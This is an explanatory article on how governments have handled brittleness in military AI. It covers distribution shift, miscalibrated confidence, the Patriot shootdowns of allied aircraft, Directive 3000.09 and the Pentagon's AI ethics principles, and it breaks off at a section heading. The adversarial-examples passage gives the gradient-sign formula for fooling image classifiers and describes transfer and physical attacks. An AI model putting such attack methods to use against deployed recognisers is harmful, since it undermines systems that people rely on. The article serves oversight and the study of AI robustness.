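# How governments and the public have responded to known brittleness in military AI

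## What brittleness is and who is meant to catch it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in satellite and drone images, steer aircraft, summarise intelligence reports and propose targets. Some of this software runs inside autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Much of the rest consists of decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets or actions for a person to approve. Both are prone to brittleness, meaning that they perform well in familiar conditions but their performance drops sharply, often without warning, in unfamiliar ones. A program that recognises tanks well in clear desert air may miss them in fog or forest, and its display may give no sign of the failure.

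People inside the military describe the problem openly. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025), of the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, warn about the nine-level scale the US Department of Defense uses to rate a technology's maturity. An AI component can reach level 7, which means a prototype works in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

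### Ordinary error and brittleness

Every target recognition system makes some mistakes, even in the conditions its makers designed it for. If testers find that a system misses one target in twenty, a commander can plan around that rate, for instance by sending a second sensor. Outside the tested conditions, a brittle system might miss one target in five or four in five, and the commander cannot tell which from the test results.

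A component is usually called brittle if it works very well inside some bounds and breaks readily outside them. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) disputed both parts of that description. By aviation software standards, the AI of the day did not work very well anywhere. The loosest numerical target in those standards is one failure per thousand hours, and a system examining ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet it. The best image classifiers still erred more than once in a hundred tries.

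Lohn distorted a thousand photographs in ten ways, including blurring, darkening, speckling and partly covering them. He applied the distortions at ten strengths and ran five standard networks on the results. Accuracy often fell gradually rather than suddenly, though the pattern varied. A gradual decline helps testers a little, because they can measure it in advance if they test with strong enough distortions. All five networks were less accurate when many small patches, like falling snow, hid part of a photograph than when one large patch hid the same area.

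### Distribution shift

The basic cause of brittleness is distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Developers build an image recogniser by running labelled images through a network of adjustable numbers and changing the numbers until the outputs match the labels. The network can end up using any feature that separates the labels, even one that isn't part of the object.

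Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much networks can rely on the background in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles on which networks score about 99%. Shaya trained and tested a network on images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground. From the ground alone, the network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

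On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new ones. Hiding the background raised the score on new scenes to 30.8%, so the background was causing some of the errors, but most of the drop remained.

Shaya also varied the radar's downward viewing angle. Networks trained at one angle scored 83–89% at that angle. The average score fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. The decline was a slope, as Lohn described, but it was steep, and the largest drop came in the first 15 degrees.

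The pattern holds for other sensors and other targets. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 detectors to spot replica landmines in photographs taken in Italy, then tested them on photographs from the United States, where all 35 did worse. The top scorer on the Italian photographs found 84.7% of the mines there but only 39.7% in the American ones, and the share of its detections that were correct halved. A detector that ranked lower in Italy found 80.5% of the mines there and 67.5% in the American photographs. A buyer who compared these two only on the Italian photographs would have picked the one that did worse on the American ones.

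Errors in test data can be mistaken for brittleness. The same researchers found that an earlier release of their dataset had swapped the names of the two mine types in the American images, and that this mistake alone accounted for most of the apparent collapse.

A newer model does not necessarily help either. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) found that the choice of training data mattered more than the detector's generation or size. Their best detector still missed over 40% of drones, and it missed more when the drone was very small, flew against city clutter or was about as warm as its background. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a single classifier on 289 cropped images of military vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine. It scored 81%, 45% and 88% on the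 three videos. They link the spread to video quality, though the sample was small.

Planning software has the same problem as vision software. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) describes a simulation in which a software mission coordinator performed well when the fire it had to handle always started in the same place, but proved brittle when the starting point changed.

A new landscape or camera angle changes how things look but not the task. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes this from a change in base rates, where things look the same but appear more or less often, such as fewer tanks among more tractors. The meaning of a label can also change, as when pickup trucks start carrying rocket launchers. Even when nothing in the world has changed, people may knowingly use a system outside the conditions its designers defined, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance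 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out.

### Adversarial input

In war, opponents try to cause the shift. An adversarial input is something an opponent changes on purpose to make an AI system err, and it can be simple. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) describes a test in which marines inside a cardboard box advanced on an autonomous weapon and its sensors never detected them.

Lohn distinguishes attacks from natural shift by noting that an enemy, unlike snow, changes its behaviour to defeat a recogniser. This is why defences that work against one trick often fail against the next. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, make the general point that evidence gathered under one type of change does not establish robustness under another. For example, tests in rain and fog do not show whether a recogniser can handle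 camouflage.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. The score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten outputs marked 90% are right. An operator could then discard outputs below some threshold and trust the rest.

Distribution shift makes a model's confidence a less reliable safeguard, as well as making the model less accurate. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) attributes this finding to 2019 work by Ovadia and colleagues. *CALIBER* (2026) likewise warns that current language models' confidence may not stay reliable on data unlike their training data, even if it is reliable on similar data. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right perhaps 25% of the time, rather than the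 supposed 90%.

Calibration can fail even in ordinary settings. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model that reads both images and text answered 2,000 questions about pictures. Its average confidence was 0.999, but it was right only 55.6% of the time. On a different task, its confidence was again at the top of the scale, and it was right 91.1% of the time. The way the researchers computed confidence over very short answers may explain part of this. But a smaller model was underconfident, with middling confidence and 92.2% accuracy, so no single confidence threshold would have worked for either model across tasks.

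A system might instead flag inputs that look unfamiliar. Lohn objects that a flag helps only if there is something safe to do next. A driver-assistance program can return control to the driver, but a drone with jammed communications can't hand control to anyone.

### Invented facts and changing answers

Large language models, the kind of AI that writes text, are brittle in their own ways. Users can ask them almost anything, so it is hard to say where familiar conditions end.

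Language models sometimes state an invented fact as fluently as a true one, which engineers call hallucination. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests commercial models, measures it as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, or roughly how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets ten wrong and declines ten would score 50%, although only a tenth of its responses were false. In September 2026 the firm reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rate can fall considerably from one model to the next, so a military user's exposure depends heavily on which one the department has bought.

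A model can also give different answers to the same question. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) describes a wargame in which researchers asked models for free-form advice and scored how much the replies differed. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness built into text generation did. Some of the recommended actions had almost nothing in common. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and the size of the effect may well have changed. But a sound answer to one wording of a question still gives testers little evidence about how a model will answer another.

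### A worked example

Suppose a recogniser scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. The numbers here are illustrative and describe no actual system. It finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. That gives 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so it is right in 95 of 590 alerts, or 16%. In general:

share of alerts that are right = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + other objects × false-alarm rate)

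So far this is ordinary error. The system is working as designed, and most of its alerts are wrong simply because targets are rare.

The system's brittleness appears when it is moved to a new landscape, where it finds 60% of the targets and wrongly flags 15% of everything else. It produces 60 correct alerts and 1,485 false ones, so about 4% of its alerts are correct. Missed targets rise from five to 40.

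Overall accuracy, the figure a brochure is likely to carry, hides most of this. It falls only from 95% to about 85%. (A recogniser that never flagged anything would score 99%.)

The alerts alone do not show what went wrong, either. If the recogniser keeps its original rates of 95% and 5% but only 20 of the 10,000 objects are targets, it is right in 19 of 518 alerts, which is also about 4%. An operator would therefore see nearly the same hit rate from a broken recogniser as from a working one in a place with few targets. To tell them apart, someone has to check what was really on the ground, including the targets that never triggered an alert.

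### Who could catch the fault

In the United States, brittleness could be caught by the developer, the military service that buys the system, or one of three specialised bodies. The testing office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, was created by Congress in 1983 and is part of the Pentagon. It oversees operational testing, in which ordinary troops try a weapon under realistic conditions, as opposed to the developer's own tests. The Pentagon's AI office, formally the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, oversees AI policy across the department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress.

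| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the model's internals, failures in its own tests; often little of how troops use it | A release, or a use that its contract rules out |
| Military service | Its own requirements, trials and reports from the field | Purchase, fielding and continued use |
| Testing office | Operational test plans and results for the programmes it oversees | An inadequate test plan, by refusing approval; it has no veto over fielding |
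| Pentagon's AI office | AI policy and projects across the department | Projects it runs itself; elsewhere it works mainly through policy |
| GAO | Documents and interviews across many programmes, usually after the main decisions | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations |
| Congress | Official reports, hearings and briefings | Funding, and by law the fielding itself |
| Human operator | The live output, and sometimes the scene | One output at a time, if there is time |

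The same organization rarely has both the knowledge to catch brittleness and the power to act on it. The developer knows which landscapes the training data left out but may never learn where the system was deployed. The military service does know and can withdraw the system, but it is also the customer that wanted the capability.

Outsiders can examine only what the others let them. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of auditor. The first can only query a system and see its outputs, the second can inspect the model's inner workings, and the third also gets the code, data and internal test results. Only someone with access to the training data could have noticed in advance that a mine detector had been trained entirely on data from Italy.

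Test results also go out of date, because each applies to one version of the software and troops may already be using another. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Software-Defined Defence* that armed forces buy platforms on a cycle of decades, while the AI models on board must change within days or hours.

A GAO audit examined the Pentagon office charged since 2022 with overseeing responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026.

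Some of these checks are required by law and others only by the department's own policy. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes a Pentagon board that can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. The board cannot waive a requirement that Congress has written into the annual defence authorisation act, the law it usually uses to set rules on military AI. Plummer, a former defence official who now works for an advocacy group, wants Congress to use that act to require safety certification, and also wants an independent team to try to break every AI system before it enters the chain from detection to attack.

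If all of these miss the fault, the operator is the last check, and the only one present when the conditions change. For an autonomous weapon, the operator's check may end at activation. For a decision-support system, it depends on the operator being willing and able to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kane and Chaudhry expect language models to make it worse, because people will defer to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. They cite no study for this, though the mechanism is plausible. Browne and Bailey add that military operators have sometimes trusted automation blindly and sometimes rejected sound advice.

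In the worked example, at ten seconds an alert, checking the 590 alerts in the familiar landscape takes about an hour and 40 minutes, and checking the 1,545 in the new one takes more than four hours. An operator short of time could easily approve alerts without checking them, or start ignoring them and miss the 60 real targets as well. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, argues for judging the human and the machine as one system when the software recommends actions under uncertainty. On that view, a test that scores only the recogniser leaves out the operator, who makes the final decision.

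## Early failures and the first rules, 1983–2018

Congress created the testing office in September 1983, after years in which weapons that seemed adequate on paper performed badly in the field. The M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, did the most to discredit the old system. Neither weapon involved AI, but the law that followed also covers weapons that do.

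### The rifle, the gun and the testing office

The watchdog group POGO, in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, quotes a marine whose unit counted its rifles after each fight and sometimes found half not working. Part of the cause was that the tests did not match use in the field. The journalist James Fallows reported in the *Atlantic* in 1981 that troops in Vietnam got cartridges with a new gunpowder that made the rifle jam more, but the Army let the manufacturer run its acceptance tests with the old powder.

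Officials made poor use of the test results for the Sergeant York gun. The Army's own test agency listed many faults but did not analyse what would happen if the Army fielded the gun with them, or how much better it would be than the gun it was replacing.

Government auditors thought the problems went well beyond two weapons. In GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation* (June 1983), they told Congress that the Pentagon was short of aerial targets and equipment to simulate enemy electronics, and so was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they would perform. They also worried that decision-makers were under too much pressure from their programmes to weigh test results properly. Congress passed the law three months later. A House subcommittee had investigated the M16 in 1967, so the response was slow, despite soldiers' deaths and a scandal.

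The statute, titled *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* in the U.S. Code, is mostly about independence. The director is a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The president can remove the director but must tell Congress why. The director can go to the secretary of defence without anyone's approval, see any test record in the department, and send observers to any operational test. The director also reports to Congress every year. The officials who buy weapons have no authority over the office.

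The office also approves test plans. Before a major weapon enters full-rate production, the director must tell the secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. According to POGO, the services can often buy no more than about a tenth of the planned total until then. In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, after a dispute over whether the Army had fired realistic weapons at its Bradley fighting vehicle.

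Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York in August 1985, after further tests and about $1.8 billion in spending.

### What independent testers caught

GAO's *Impact of DOD's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1997), which examined 13 weapons, is the best early evidence on whether the office made a difference. Several of the cases look a lot like the problems testers now face with AI.

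The Army had made more than 50 design changes to its Javelin anti-tank missile since the main operational test, and considered technical tests enough to clear the new version. The testing office insisted on another operational test in which soldiers would carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed pin and wiring harness, which the Army redesigned.

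For an upgrade to the radar on the AWACS surveillance aircraft, the office required tests across eight combinations of terrain, with real Soviet equipment as targets and ordinary crews instead of the engineers who had flown the development tests. For the sensor fuzed weapon, a bomb whose submunitions detect vehicles by their heat, it required tests in all weathers, at all altitudes and against countermeasures. Those tests confirmed that the weapon became less effective as altitude, dive angle and time of flight increased, which commanders can take into account when planning its use.

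The services complained that much of the extra testing was unnecessary or more than they could afford. In 1994 the Pentagon proposed legislation to narrow the office's authority, but GAO opposed it and Congress did not adopt it. GAO found that the testing became more realistic and left fewer unknowns, but it could not determine how much better the weapons did in war or how often the prospect of an independent test made a programme fix a fault early.

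The law also has a large gap, because the office can expose a bad weapon but cannot stop it. POGO gives the F-35 fighter as a case in which the purchase went ahead despite reports of serious deficiencies. In 1997 the office did not even have to report before troops received a weapon, only before full-rate production, and the services disputed its authority over tests after that point. That arrangement suits a missile better than a program. Software has no production line, and developers may change it every week after the main test is over. (The office's capacity matters too, and the Pentagon cut its staff by more than half in 2025.)

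### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written by hand and did not learn from data, but it was still brittle. Investigators later described nearly every problem that people now raise about AI in weapons.

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one by speed, height and path, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew sits in a windowless van and sees the objects as symbols on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it.

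On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending on its return to base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classed it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired. The missile killed the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

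A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in the world rather than the few Iraq might have had. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment had yet to arrive, so the crew had no good way to check what other radars had detected. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

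Within two days a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and hit it with a missile. No one was hurt. Commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the launchers could not fire without a further step.

The new safeguard did not prevent the second shootdown, because it depended on the crew remembering what mode the system was in. On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 near the false track and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

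The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005. The board judged Patriot a success against its intended targets because the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and hit at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same war, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged, so even a tiny error rate was dangerous. As a hypothetical example, if the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would see about four false missiles along with the nine real ones.

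The board named three shortcomings. The system for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly. The batteries lacked a shared picture of the sky. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, an approach that suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

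At least one of these faults was known before the war. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, later wrote with Anna Mares that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later upgrades, and the crews' training did not cover it.

### Directive 3000.09

The Patriot deaths led to changes in equipment and procedure, but not to a statute like the one that followed the M16 and the Sergeant York. Nine years later, the Pentagon wrote its first general rules for autonomous weapons as internal policy. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued them as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive came before the first UN talks on such weapons.

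The original text, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it that month, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by a human operator." The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops the word "human" but otherwise keeps the definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but any tank of a given model does not.

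Every weapon in both categories must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot, though people often believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy*, an analysis the think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision, describes an army colonel in charge of counter-drone technology who thought the policy forbade autonomy in uses it expressly exempts from senior review.

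That review is the directive's strongest check. In the 2023 version, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development, and the vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before fielding. The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had the same two stages. Many weapons never reach the review:

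| Kind of weapon | Operator's part | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets; software may find, track and rank the candidates | No |
| Autonomous but supervised, defending bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against equipment | Can step in and stop an engagement | No |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | May have none after activation | No |
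| Other autonomous weapons | May have none after activation | Yes, twice |

A Patriot battery that defends a base in automatic mode fits the second row, so it would not need the senior review, even though this kind of weapon killed three allied airmen. There is a case for the exemption, since a crew under mass missile attack can't approve every shot and armed forces have used such defences for decades. But the 2003 deaths showed that an operator's power to intervene offers little protection when the screen is wrong and there is a minute to decide.

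The testing rules are broader and also apply to exempt weapons. Testers must try a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Software changes made after the main operational test call for further testing to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. On paper, this fills some of the gap that the 1983 law left for software.

Several provisions deal with brittleness directly, although the word does not appear. The definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Before approving a weapon for fielding, the reviewers must check that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, its input data and its use. A weapon that has passed needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or intended environment "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved.

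Officials decide how much difference counts as substantial. The requirement to show that AI is robust "according to design requirements" is also weak, because a recogniser that fails in forest can meet requirements that mention only desert.

The directive leaves out much of military AI, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, and anything that isn't a weapon system. It binds only the Pentagon, so it does not apply to the CIA, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The largest omission in practice is decision-support software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, object that this exclusion rests on the false assumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person still authorises the strike. By then the software has already determined which targets the person sees, and in what order. They want the directive to require careful human review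 of every target that AI generates, and a named individual accountable for each engagement. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing rules.

The 2023 revision changed the directive's form more than its substance. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart, a working group to advise on reviews, and the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. In a Pentagon news item carried by DoD ManTech, an official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change." Human Rights Watch agreed that little had changed and considered the revised directive inadequate.

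The Pentagon reveals little about the review. DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that it had asked for months how the department was carrying out the review. Outsiders cannot tell whether the process is strict or a formality without knowing how many weapons officials have reviewed, exempted or turned down.

The directive was due for another revision in 2026. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle and argues for extending the rules to the software that links detection to attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead.

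The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is far harder to meet than design requirements, and the new directive is supposed to be consistent with it. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as far as the public record shows, no new version had appeared by early December 2026 and the January 2023 text remained in force. Meanwhile, a Senate committee had voted to put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted that the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like either.

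### First warnings about learned systems

When Carter signed the original directive, the technology behind most of today's military AI had only just proved itself. In the autumn of 2012, a neural network won the main international image recognition contest by a wide margin. Such a network learns its rules from examples, so engineers cannot read those rules as they could, in principle, read Patriot's.

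In December 2013, Christian Szegedy of Google and six colleagues reported that they could take a photograph that a network recognised correctly, change it too slightly for a person to notice, and make the network misclassify it. Other networks, including some trained on different data, often misclassified the same altered photograph.

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation in 2014, along with a quick way to make such images:

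altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient shows, for each number in the image, whether raising it would increase or reduce the network's error. The attacker moves every number by the same tiny amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Changing one number this little has almost no effect, but a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and the effects add up. In their best-known example, a network was 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda. After a change about as small as an ordinary image file can record, it was 99.3% confident that the picture showed a gibbon.

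Training networks on altered images partly protected them from this attack. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it cut one network's error rate under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

It mattered to military users whether an enemy could fool an image recogniser without access to the network, and whether this would work outside a computer. By 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had shown that an attacker could send queries to someone else's image recogniser, train an imitation on the answers, and use it to design images that fooled the original. The same year, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures and photographed them with a phone, and many still fooled the network. In 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle from most angles. All of these networks are long obsolete, and none was a military system. But the experiments showed, before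 the Pentagon fielded much of this technology, that a network's high accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy against an opponent.

JASON, a group of independent scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, delivered a report on AI to the Pentagon in January 2017. JASON was enthusiastic about the progress of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, but found the field immature in the qualities engineers expect of dependable systems, such as reliability, accountability and resistance to attack. It was unclear whether the usual methods for verifying software could work on these networks. JASON called this a potential roadblock to military use, above all in lethal systems.

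Three months later, on 26 April 2017, Deputy Secretary of Defence Robert Work issued a memo setting up the team that became known as Maven. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to find objects of interest in it, beginning with the campaign against Islamic State. The team chose 38 classes of object, had people label them in archived footage, and trained neural networks on the labelled footage. The software was in use in the Middle East by December.

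There was a reasonable case for going ahead. Maven's first software only pointed things out to analysts, who were already missing a great deal. Because it did not fire weapons, it was not a weapon system, and Directive 3000.09 did not apply to it.

Distribution shift appeared within days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran Project Maven, told *Defense One* in December 2017 that the place where the team first used the software had more scrub, fewer buildings and different animals than the training footage. The team retrained the software repeatedly in its first week, which Shanahan considered a normal part of putting AI into the field. It can be normal if engineers are on hand, someone is checking the output, and the first few days of errors do little harm, as was the case for Maven in 2017. In 2018 Google, one of Maven's contractors, decided not to renew its contract after employees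 protested, but the project kept growing.

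## Ethical principles and failed field tests, 2019–2022

In 2018, the year Google's employees protested against Maven, the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel of outsiders from business, technology and universities, to propose ethical principles for its use of AI. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the board. It proposed five principles in October 2019, and Defence Secretary Mark Esper adopted a revised version on 21 February 2020. Over the next two years, the Pentagon turned the principles into a list of priorities and then into a plan, while its own people were finding out how easily AI software failed.

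### Five principles

The principles were not intended to slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Defense Innovation Board considered a competitive advantage in AI essential to national security, and the Associated Press article *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) noted that the department was preparing to speed up its use of AI on the battlefield.

| Principle | Requirement | Effect on a brittle target recogniser |
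|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Someone answers for an error, but may not notice it in time |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Little, unless lopsided training data counts as bias |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and can examine its methods, data sources and design | A buyer could see which landscapes the training data left out |
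| Reliable | Each AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life | Testers need not try it anywhere else |
| Governable | The AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves | Helps only if a person or a program notices the failure |

Of the principles, "Reliable" comes closest to addressing brittleness. Read strictly, it would stop troops from using a recogniser in a forest if its defined use was in deserts, because it would not have been tested in forests. But someone would have to define the use narrowly and enforce that definition during an operation, and the principle does not specify who should do either.

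The adopted wording was also softer in places than the board's. According to ANSI (2019), the US standards body, the board wanted the department to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The final text refers to minimising bias and does not mention harm.

The principles have one clear advantage over Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, because they cover all of the department's AI, including decision-support software. But they are much vaguer. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommended that the Pentagon borrow definitions of accuracy and robustness from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement standards. Neither word is among the five principles, and without definitions testers have nothing to measure a system against.

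### Six tenets and 64 tasks

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence, reaffirmed the principles on 26 May 2021 and added six "foundational tenets" for what the Pentagon now called Responsible AI. The Department of Defense (2021) memo used them to divide up the work:

- **Governance:** clear oversight, policies and incentives.
- **Warfighter trust:** training for troops, and a framework for testing and monitoring.
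- **Product and acquisition lifecycle:** tools and risk management from development onwards.
- **Requirements validation:** Responsible AI in the documents that set out what a new system must do.
- **Ecosystem:** cooperation with allies, companies and universities.
- **Workforce:** recruiting and training people who understand all this.

The trust tenet is the most relevant to brittleness. Its testing framework was to combine live monitoring, user feedback and the algorithm's own confidence scores. Monitoring and feedback could reveal a failure in an unfamiliar place, but confidence scores are a much weaker safeguard, as the Air Force found before the end of the year.

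Hicks gave senior officials 14 days to name representatives to a working council, and gave the council 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to finish a plan. The plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, came out in June 2022, eight months late.

It contained 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, sorted by tenet and assigned to particular offices. As GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, the Pentagon's AI office was to write the guidance while the military services and defence agencies carried out most of the work, for which they had to find the staff and resources themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was to appoint people to lead the others. (GAO was still finding gaps in staffing and coordination in October 2026.)

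### Whom the documents bound

All three documents were internal policy. The principles bound the department's personnel as any instruction from the secretary does. The 2021 memo bound officials more concretely by requiring named offices to send representatives, hold training and deliver reports by set dates, and the 2022 plan also assigned tasks to offices. The law firm Perkins Coie described the memo as a call to build the principles into the Pentagon's requirements and purchasing, so contractors would have to follow them only once they appeared in a contract.

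None of the three set a minimum accuracy or gave any office new power to keep a failing system out of the field. Directive 3000.09 did require senior officials to approve certain weapons, and the 1983 law required an independent director to report on major ones to Congress. A service that used a recogniser in a forest without testing it there would have violated a principle, but people outside the chain of command might not have found out.

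The Pentagon had some excuse for adopting broad principles in 2020 rather than setting a pass mark for learned software, because engineers did not agree on how to test it. It could adopt the principles quickly and apply them to everything, and worried officials could cite them. Whether the principles had any further effect depended on what happened when a test went badly.

### The Air Force target recogniser

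Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described one such test in December 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, in *Defense One*, is the main public account. An experimental program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

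The 90% in the headline was the confidence score the program gave its own answers, not a measured success rate. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy. An officer who trusted the score would expect two of 20 detections to be wrong, but about 15 would be.

The test changed the sensor and the number of missiles as well as the viewing angle, so it can't show how much of the drop in accuracy the angle caused. People usually blame the angle, and it may well have caused a lot of the drop, since changing the angle alone made accuracy collapse in Shaya's later radar experiments. But a new sensor can also greatly reduce accuracy, and so can a scene with several objects when the training scenes had one.

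Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the first set of data, no number of images and no definition of a right answer. The 25% figure could mean that the program missed three missiles in four, or that it found them all but raised three false alarms for each, which is a different problem. It is also unclear whether this was a field test. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original article mentions only data from two sensors. However, Simpson had little reason to exaggerate a failure by Simpson's own service.

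Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing automatic target recognition. Armed forces have difficulty with the obvious remedy, collecting more varied data. Carmakers can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every side, but armed forces may have many overhead images and few from other angles, and they cannot arrange to photograph Russian or Chinese missiles as needed. Some developers therefore generate artificial training images from real ones. This may help, but using a recogniser trained on artificial missiles to identify real ones introduces another distribution shift.

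### The marines and the cardboard box

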